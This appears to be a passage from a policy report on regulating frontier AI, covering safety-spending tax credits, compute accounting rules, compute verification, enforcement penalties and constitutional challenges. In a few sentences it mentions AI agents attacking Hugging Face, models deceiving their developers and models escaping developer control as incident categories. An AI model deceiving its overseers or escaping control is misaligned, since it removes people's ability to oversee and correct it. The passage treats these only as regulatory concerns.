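With a tax credit, the developer decides both what to study and whether to spend anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed the most detailed version to Congress, the 25% credit that Haykel explains. Under the group's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the credit would expire after ten years so that Congress would have to review it. The proposal's publication requirement allows redactions for security, and companies would also have to maintain a public plan for managing their models' risks. Outsiders would therefore see more than they would under a floor with no publication rule, but only from companies that claimed the credit.

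If developers must spend more than the previous year, drafters still have to decide whether the credit applies to all the spending or only to the increase. Suppose the example developer raises its safety spending from $500 million to $550 million. A 20% credit on all of it would cost the Treasury $110 million, or $2.20 for each extra dollar of safety work, while a 20% credit on the increase would cost $10 million, or 20 cents per extra dollar.

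If a credit pays only for increases in spending, and this year's spending becomes next year's baseline, a developer that spends more now makes the next credit harder to earn. It might do better by alternating years of low and high spending. An average of several earlier years is a steadier baseline, and the simpler version of the federal research credit already uses one.

The existing research credit also weakens the case for a new one. It covers qualifying research whether the work makes a model safer or more powerful, so a developer can already claim it for some of both. A safety credit would add to it and, more importantly, make safety work cheaper relative to capability work. But the developer could spend the savings on anything, so $100 million in credits could pay for $100 million more capability research.

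Evidence on ordinary research tax credits gives a rough idea of how much a credit would increase safety spending. Hall and Van Reenen's 2000 review, *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, concluded that a dollar of credit produces about a dollar of additional research. If safety research responded the same way, a 20% credit on all safety spending would raise the example developer's spending from $500 million to $625 million and cost the Treasury $125 million. The $625 million would be about 6% of the developer's research budget, far below one third. Even with a 20% credit on the whole increase needed to reach one third, the developer would still pay $2.27 billion of that increase.

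A credit also does little for a company with no tax to pay. Haykel suggests making it refundable, so that the Treasury pays the difference in cash, or letting developers sell it to profitable companies. Either change would help loss-making developers but would also make the credit a direct subsidy to some of the best-funded companies in the world. The credit's main practical advantage is that it needs no annual appropriation once it is in the tax code.

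The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests using incentives to move resources away from automated AI research only if that research passes a threshold for severe risk. Developers could move the resources into research that makes further automation safer or into spreading existing AI to more users. This avoids paying for safety work before anyone needs it. But if Gan is right that early knowledge protects the most, the best time to pay for it is before the research passes the threshold.

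## Measuring compute and safety spending

Every ceiling, floor, levy or tax credit depends on measuring what a developer did. If the law doesn't say what to count, two honest accountants can reach very different totals for the same project. They will disagree about which calculations belong to a model when measuring compute, and they may disagree about what safety work is when measuring safety spending.

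### Which calculations belong to a model

The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token covers only the main training run. Developers also run experiments that fail, use other models to write training data, and adjust a model after its main run. California's SB 53 counts the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule of counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and give examples of what to include and leave out.

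The European Commission excludes failed experiments from the compute count, reasoning that they improve a model only through what people learn from them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would also exclude them in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count them, because developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Casper and colleagues have the better argument in that case, since a developer that trains five versions to get one good model has used five runs' worth of compute. Their argument is weaker for an early experiment that taught the company something it used in ten later models.

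Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. If the data isn't public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, so a developer that generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and discards the rest must count all 100. Erben and colleagues would count only data tailored to the model in training, since any other model could learn from the rest. Their example of tailored data is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would omit more than 99% of the compute.

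A model can also learn from a more capable one, its teacher, in a process called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. Casper and colleagues use this case to argue for counting the teacher's training too, which the Commission doesn't require.

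Combining finished models creates a similar problem. If a developer joins ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each into one, the Commission's approach gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would generally record 10^25, the size of the largest component, because ten similar models are rarely ten times as capable as one.

Sometimes a different company does the later training. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, this company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company could normally use up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties.

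Training compute thresholds usually exclude the compute a model uses to answer customers. But if a developer saves those answers and trains its next model on them, the same compute has both served customers and produced training data. Legislators need to specify whether it counts toward the threshold.

### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting a project's compute and technical cost. They exclude wages and hardware purchases.

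1. Count everything the developer spends on developing the model, including rejected versions and teacher models.
2. Leave out the cost of free, openly available resources that other people made.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
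6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and apply the legal duties to a developer that crosses either one.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The second principle needs an exception, because a developer could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months.

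The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then shift much of their work into categories that don't count. But their own rule would make companies assign years of overlapping research to particular models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear.

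Their third principle is meant to avoid penalising safety work. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from capability training and often improves capability too. The Commission's workable compromise is to count all training but leave out tests, which don't change the model. Under a threshold, counting safety training has little effect on developers, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests takes a small part of the total compute. The case for an exemption is stronger under a ceiling, because a developer close to the limit might skip that training.

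The sixth principle accounts for the fact that a developer's spending doesn't always track its use of compute. Paying people to write data is expensive but uses no chips, while generating data with models is cheap but takes a lot of compute. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's vetoed SB 1047 would from 2027 have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than a quantity of compute set by a state office and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fall in prices could therefore have put a model outside the law without making it any less capable.

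### One project on both sides of 10^26

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It has already trained a teacher model of the same size on 12.5 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens of private training data at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the developer keeps a tenth of those tokens. The table applies the Commission's rules and the principles of Casper and colleagues to the whole project, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

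| Work | Compute used | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Generating private training data | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | 0.1 | 0.1 | Left out |
| Training the teacher | 3.0 | Left out | 3.0 |
| Failed runs | 1.0 | Left out | 1.0 |
| Training models that score answers | 0.1 | Left out | 0.1 |
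| **Total** | **12.2** | **8.1** | **12.1** |

The project's compute totals 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP under one rule and 1.21 × 10^26 under the other. The developer would count as a frontier developer if California used the broader rule. Orrick's description of SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so the total under that law appears to be about 7.3 × 10^25. The developer would then fall outside the law unless it had trained a larger model.

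The method of estimation can also move the project across the line. The rule of thumb uses the design of the model, but a developer can instead start from its chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved

If the developer used 50,000 H100 chips for 49 days and assumes they ran at 40% of their top speed, the main run comes to 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^25. The higher figure is 1.4 times the lower, which is about the average difference Erben and colleagues found between the two methods across 23 pairs of estimates. Using the higher figure raises the Commission's total from 8.1 × 10^25 to 10.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above 10^26.

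Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. That gives 7.1 for the main run and 9.2 for the project, so the project would stay below the line. The Commission lets developers choose a method as long as the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. A report of 8.1 would therefore be acceptable even if the true total were 10.5.

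A 30% error in a compute estimate matters more under a ceiling than under a threshold. A law that forbids runs above 10^26 FLOP must specify who bears the risk of a wrong estimate. It could require the estimate plus its margin of error to stay under the limit. A developer could then plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Checking the figures

Regulators mostly have to rely on developers' own reports of the compute they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU rules, President Biden's revoked order, and Britain's voluntary system all lacked an independent technical way to check these reports. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms that could help and rated how ready each was. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of other people's work, but where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment.

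| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own records | Chips, hours and model size | The developer controls them | In use |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours each customer rented | They miss chips the developer owns | Usable now |
| Electricity use | Large, steady computing loads | Other heavy computing looks similar | Usable now for rough checks |
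| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Inspectors can't be there all the time | Usable now |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting large amounts | Customers can use several companies | Needs some engineering |
| Register of chips and their locations | Who holds each chip, and where | Existing chips have to be found and added | Needs some engineering |
| Meters built into chips | Operations performed | Owners may tamper with them | Needs research |
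| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a run matches its description | The methods are immature | Needs research |

A regulator can already ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate if they differ widely. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. They would also investigate any model that performs much better than expected from its reported compute, and protect employees who expose false figures. Comparing estimates won't catch a developer that invents a consistent set of numbers, so the regulator also needs records from someone other than the developer.

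Cloud companies already log chip types, hours of use and network connections for billing. These records are less useful when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or closely tied. Software can also judge from how chips behave whether they are training an AI model. One set of classifiers did this with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work.

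Inspectors can calculate the most computation a site could have performed by counting its chips. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s running at top speed perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations at the usual 16-bit precision, so a site of that size can't reach 10^26 in that time. It could if it used 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. Inspectors therefore need to know which precision the developer used as well as how many chips it had.

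A chip register would make these visits more useful, because inspectors could compare the chips in the building with those on the list. A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that running such a system would cost under $1 million over several years.

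Secure meters inside the chips would provide the most direct evidence, but they are years away. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2027, a legislature could rely on them starting between about 2032 and 2035. Until then, laws would have to rely on ordinary records and inspections.

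All these checks are harder to apply to a data centre that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal which building they are in. Sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips are harder to detect because satellite images reveal large sites by their cooling equipment, and smaller sites use the same kind as ordinary buildings. One automated classifier missed all four of the smaller data centres in its sample.

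Most domestic law would apply to large companies whose main data centres are public knowledge. For these companies, misleading descriptions of known work are a more likely problem than hidden data centres. A developer could also spread its work among several cloud companies, and none of them would see the total unless the law let them share records.

### What counts as safety work

A legal definition of safety spending can start with work that clearly qualifies. Casper and colleagues give three examples of activities that only reduce risk: removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks. Much of what companies call safety work is harder to classify.

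Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want. It also turns a raw model into a product people will pay for. A safety floor should leave out most of this training but could count work on cases where customers' wishes and the public's interests conflict, such as a user asking for help with a weapon.

Unlike some other safety spending, cybersecurity spending usually adds nothing to a model's abilities. Protecting a powerful model's parameters from theft can prevent great harm, since a thief could remove its safeguards. But a company would protect its most valuable property anyway. The law could count only security spending beyond what a commercial firm would normally need, though someone would have to decide what that level is.

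Product testing ranges from checking that a chatbot gives correct refund information to checking whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Both kinds of test can use the same staff and software, so a department's name is a poor guide to its work. The law should classify tests by the harm they are meant to detect.

Interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers, is the hardest research to classify as safety spending. It may one day help testers detect that a model is deceiving them, but it may also help engineers build a better model, and researchers often can't know in advance which use their work will have. Excluding it would discourage some of the most promising safety research, while counting all of it would give companies an easy way to meet a safety spending requirement.

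The definition of safety spending can matter more than the percentage in the law. Suppose a developer with a $10 billion budget spends $150 million on clear safety work, $100 million on interpretability, $400 million on instruction-following, $250 million on cybersecurity and $200 million on product testing. Its safety share is 1.5% if only the clear safety work counts and 11% if all five categories count, so whether it meets a 5% floor depends on the definition.

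Casper and colleagues would make developers justify each safety exemption from the compute count in writing, in enough detail for an auditor to check. A safety floor needs the same rule. If a legislature adopted both a floor and a compute ceiling that exempts safety work, a company could relabel a capability project as safety work to count it towards the floor and exclude it from the ceiling.

### Money, compute, staff time or results

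Money is the most complete measure because it covers salaries, chips, outside contractors and grants. Accountants also know how to audit it. But a company can inflate the price of the same work.

Measuring in compute avoids the problem of price, and the company's systems log compute use automatically. The logs record how long a job ran but not what it was for, so someone still has to label each job. Measuring in compute also undercounts work that people do, such as interviewing biologists about what a terrorist would need to know.

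Safety work can also be measured in staff time, but researchers often divide their week between safety and capability work and would have to estimate the split themselves. Counting hours also gives a new graduate's time the same weight as a leading scientist's.

The choice of measure can decide whether a company complies. A developer might employ 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and spend $9 billion on research computing. If it assigns 100 of the researchers to safety and gives them 2% of the computing, its safety share is 10% by staff, 2% by compute and 2.8% by money. It would meet a 5% floor measured by staff, but not one measured by compute or money. The low compute share could mean that the safety team lacks the chips to test its ideas, and a regulator who measured only staff would miss this.

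The public wants results, but they make a poor basis for a legal minimum. A year of good research may show only that a promising method doesn't work. Companies would also publish many small papers if the law counted papers, or train their models specifically for safety tests if it rewarded passing them. Results are more useful for judging whether the required spending achieved anything and whether its definition needs to change.

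A legislature that wants one measure should probably choose compute for developers' own research, since an auditor can compare the labels on a sample of jobs with the code that ran. It could also require a minimum number of staff, because chips are of little use without people to plan the experiments.

### What companies devote to safety now

The most useful current figure is still Anthropic's own estimate that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety. The estimate is based on a week of labelled work, which is better evidence than a general promise, but a single week can be misleading. If a large training run doubled the company's other research compute the following week, the safety share would fall to about 3% even if safety researchers used as much compute as before.

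The 6% figure is also a share of research compute only. If research took half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety received 3% of the total. A legislature that used 6% as the starting point for a floor on total compute would start too high.

The 1 to 3% that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated is a share of publications, from universities as well as companies, so it is weak evidence of how any company divides its budget. A company may also do safety work that it never publishes. OpenAI's 20% was a pledge, so it doesn't measure what the company spent.

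None of these figures gives a reliable share for the industry. Legislators could get one by making every large developer label its work in the same categories for a full year and having an auditor check a sample. If they did this before setting a floor, they would know how much a given percentage would require of each company.

### A precise rule or a broad one

A precise rule lists what counts, so developers can plan and outsiders can check compliance. But it also shows developers how to get around it. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose. Training methods also change quickly, and Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

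A broad rule, such as the Commission's instruction to count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, is harder to get around, but it gives more power to the official who interprets it. A lenient official could accept almost any research as safety work, and a hostile one could add every experiment a company had ever run to the compute total for its latest model. Complexity is also a drawback. SB 53's factors for deciding who should be covered include how complex that decision is and whether outsiders can verify it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

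A broad rule is more tolerable for a threshold than for a ceiling, because a developer that guesses wrong about a ceiling faces far worse consequences. A sensible law would combine a general rule with a list of examples that the regulator publishes and updates, and would give developers the right to a binding answer before they start.

The regulator would have to answer questions about compute quickly. Erben and colleagues think developers typically become sure that a model will cross a threshold only one to three weeks before its main run begins, and thousands of expensive chips might sit idle while a developer waited for a reply. The regulator could answer questions about safety projects when the company sets its yearly budget. It should publish its reasoning in both cases, with trade secrets removed, so that one company can't benefit from a generous interpretation that its competitors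 have never seen.

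## Penalties, orders and court challenges

To stop or penalize a breach, the government has to learn of it, prove it, and then issue an order or a fine, which the developer can challenge in court. Suppose a developer starts a 90-day training run on 1 March that will exceed a legal compute ceiling. Enforcement would normally start with a report, followed by an audit, an investigation, an order, a fine and a court review. The run would end on 29 May, probably before most of these steps had happened.

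### Reports, audits and investigations

The reports that current laws require are mostly about accidents and finished models. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives it 72 hours. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also allow 72 hours. Its list of incidents includes the theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but not the start of a very large training run. The bill would require large developers to register before they develop a frontier model, but the registration covers owners, addresses and contacts, not training plans.

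A ceiling would require notice before a training run begins. The EU AI Act comes closer to this because its two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start as soon as a provider learns that a model will pass the compute threshold, but the notice can still arrive in the middle of a run.

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly independent audit of any frontier developer that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough. Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028.

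A yearly audit on a random day would have a 25% chance of falling within the 90-day run, and a six-monthly audit would have about a 49% chance. An auditor who came later could still find the run in the company's records, but by then the model would exist. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be more likely to catch the run in progress, because they would assess a developer continuously as well as reporting at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

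The developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The bill bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would start with government examiners because no healthy market in private verification exists yet. If such a market emerged, developers would pay their verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer.

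ARI and the bill also differ over how far to protect verifiers from lawsuits. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. ARI would allow limited protection while the government is checking the same things, and withdraw it once regulators depend on private examinations. Immunity may help to attract firms into a new business, but ARI is right because a verifier that nobody can sue for carelessness has less reason to be thorough.

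An investigation can begin at any time if somebody reports a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could demand an extra assessment of one of the largest developers, for example after an incident. The European Commission already has similar powers. In the example, if an employee reported the run in mid-March, investigators would have about ten weeks to prove the breach, but they would need an order to end it.

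### Orders to stop

An order is the first step that lets the government stop a training run. The current proposals differ mainly in when a judge gets involved.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use before a hearing if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, so the Secretary could stop a model for up to 135 days before having to make a fresh finding. Until the final order, courts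 could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional.

ARI would bring in a judge much sooner. A senior official's order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only if it had substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen.

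Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk justifying the halt would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

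If a regulator had to wait a week for a judge, the 100,000 modern chips in the earlier example would do more computing in that time than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But Anthropic also has reason to fear an official who can act alone. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks the Anthropic draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns, though he concedes that this might make sense to someone who doubts the executive would use the power responsibly. thezvi, whose post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes Bullock's comments, is much harsher and accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. ARI's 72 hours seems the best compromise because it allows the government to act before a dangerous run finishes,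 and a company stopped for a bad reason would have its case before a judge within days instead of weeks.

None of these powers would reliably enforce a compute ceiling, because each depends on an imminent disaster. A developer can exceed a legal limit even when the government can't show that anyone is about to be hurt. The law should therefore let a judge stop a training run on proof that it will exceed the ceiling, which is largely a matter of arithmetic. The FRONTIER Act would likewise let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce its ordinary duties without showing any danger. Enforcing a safety spending floor is less urgent, because a developer that underspends this year can make up the shortfall next year.

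A stop order also needs to cover models derived from the forbidden one, because the company could otherwise fine-tune that model, rename it and continue. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, a FRONTIER Act order would apply to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the original's output.

Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models after training and before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would protect customers and the public from a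 dangerous release but, like any check after training, it would come too late to enforce a ceiling.

### The fines

| Law or bill | State in December 2026 | Highest fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw it |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
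| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Large developers may not operate unless registered |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Not enacted | $1 million per violation per day | Court order to comply |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Not enacted | $10 million per violation per day | Secretary of Commerce |

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act included a penalty of $1 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reported. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, kept that penalty for breaches of the reporting and audit duties. Failing to register would cost only $10,000 a day. Wilfully defying an emergency order would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

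Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with three Democrats and two other Republicans (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee session in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

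Lori Trahan's autumn rewrite would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The reported changes do not include a new level of fines.

### When a fine deters

A developer that cares only about money will obey the law if:

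penalty × chance of having to pay it > gain from the breach

Suppose the illegal 90-day run would earn the developer an extra $500 million by bringing its next product to market early. The developer has a turnover of $40 billion and would commit one violation.

| Maximum penalty | Total for 90 days | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
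| $1 million per day | $90 million | Cannot deter |
| $10 million per day | $900 million | 56% |
| 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 42% |

A developer fined $1 million a day would still be $410 million better off, even if it were certain to be caught. Renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $530 million at the prices used earlier, so the fine would be equivalent to a 17% rise in the cost of training. It would take 1,200 days for the fine to reach the $1.2 billion that Europe could charge.

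The European fine is a maximum, and a regulator might impose only a tenth of it on a first offender. At $120 million, it would no longer deter. A fine based on turnover is also smaller for a company with little revenue, yet a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a very large model. For a company with turnover below $3 billion, a penalty of $1 million a day for 90 days would exceed a fine of 3% of turnover.

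A daily fine gives the developer a continuing reason to stop, provided the law specifies when the violation ends. If the violation ends with the training run, the developer can pay $90 million and keep the model, which is the most valuable result of breaking the law. If it continues until the developer deletes the model or gets permission to keep it, the fine keeps growing. A law that sets a ceiling should use the second rule and let a judge order deletion.

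A safety floor needs a larger penalty than current proposals include. The developer in the earlier example would save $2.83 billion a year by ignoring a one-third floor, while a year of fines at $1 million a day comes to $365 million. If the chance of being caught were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $5.66 billion, or twice the shortfall, to deter this. Linking the penalty to the shortfall would mean legislators don't have to guess the right amount for each company.

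No fine can fully deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway. A developer with $20 billion in assets has no more to lose from causing $200 billion of damage than from causing $20 billion. Prison sentences help a little, because managers would face them personally, but stopping the training run is a better remedy for the worst risks.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026, so nobody knows how strictly officials will interpret the duties or how close to the maximum they will set fines. The European Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

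The best-known halt so far, the June suspension of Anthropic's models, came from the Trump administration, not from a law written for frontier AI safety. ARI reports that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A halt can cost a company far more than a fine. A company with an annual turnover of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so one day of lost sales would exceed 90 days of fines at $1 million a day. A halt seldom stops all of a company's sales, but losing even some of them would be expensive.

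An unwritten power to stop releases may deter recklessness, but developers can't comply with criteria they have never seen, and an official could use the power against a company for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal officer, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and send Congress every order within three days. The administration could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as export control, so courts might have to decide what its real reason was.

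### Challenges to an agency's authority

A developer could most easily challenge a ceiling that an agency had created under a general law. It could use the states' argument about the broadband money, that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide so large a question, and cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Supreme Court also held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

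Congress can answer both objections by writing the number into the statute and setting out how an agency may change it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. If a ceiling must fall as training improves, the statute would need to give the agency explicit power to lower it.

A related argument against a levy is that Congress has handed its taxing power to an agency. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned charges on telephone companies to fund services in poor and rural areas. The Court found that Congress had given the agency enough guidance. A safety levy with a stated purpose and a clear basis for the charge should therefore survive this challenge.

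In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. An AI agency that imposed large fines through its own judges would be open to the same challenge. The FRONTIER Act reduces that risk by requiring the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general to sue in court to collect fines.

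### Free speech

Developers might argue that training a model is a way of creating speech, as writing a book is, and that a compute ceiling restricts how much they can create. They could cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The government would reply that a ceiling limits the amount of computation, whatever the model is trained to express. The court in *Junger* also accepted that the function of code matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. If a court treated the ceiling as a neutral rule with a side effect on speech, the government would have to show that the ceiling served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

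That test could still be hard to pass. A developer's lawyers would quote Ball and Ramakrishnan on the lack of evidence for the 10^26 FLOP figure. Congress could strengthen its case by gathering evidence before choosing a number and by exempting models that developers could show were safe.

A company could challenge a spending floor as compelled speech. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that mushroom producers did not have to pay for advertising they disagreed with. A floor that lets a company choose its own experiments is less vulnerable, since paying for research is different from paying for a message. A duty to publish is more open to challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech, because the reports required opinions on controversial matters.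 A duty to report how much compute went to each safety project would be easier to defend than a duty to explain whether the company's products endanger humanity.

### Property, searches and hearings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A company that had spent $10 billion on chips could argue that a compute ceiling made the chips nearly worthless. Courts usually consider how much value the owner has lost, what it reasonably expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. The company could still use its chips for smaller runs and to serve customers, so it would probably lose, especially if the law gave it time to adjust.

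A floor is also fairly safe from a takings challenge if the company keeps control of its resources. The risk would grow if the law made developers hand over chips to public researchers. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to set aside. A levy in money would avoid this problem more easily.

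Inspections raise a different constitutional issue, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, without a chance to object first. Bullock sees Fourth Amendment problems in the access Anthropic's draft would give auditors. Drafters can reduce these problems by letting a developer take an objection quickly to a neutral judge before any penalty starts. In a compute case, the judge would have to rule very quickly, or every objection would give the developer more time to train.

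Trade secrets also need protection, because the Supreme Court has treated them as property since 1984. The FRONTIER Act would let developers black out trade secrets in published reports and exempt the verifiers' reports from public records requests.

Supreme Court precedent supports some emergency orders issued without a prior hearing. In 1981 the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public, because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A stop order for AI would have the same justification if the danger was real. The FRONTIER Act's hearing could come as late as 40 days after the order, which gives a developer a better argument against the order than it would have under ARI's 72-hour rule.

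### Federal law and the states

A valid federal law can override state law, so a bill meant to regulate developers can also remove state rules that already bind them. The June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). That wording would probably have covered state compute ceilings and safety floors.

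The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the override. A court might have to decide whether the word "new" leaves in force the duties those states had already adopted.

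Under the bill's wording, a state could probably still set a flat ceiling, because a limit on compute is none of those three things. The bill would probably block a state licence for large training runs, because its clause on audits also covers approvals that a developer needs before training if they relate to catastrophic risks. It could also block parts of a safety floor. In California's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act, the required percentage might survive without the duties to publish and verify the spending, and the state could then hardly enforce it.

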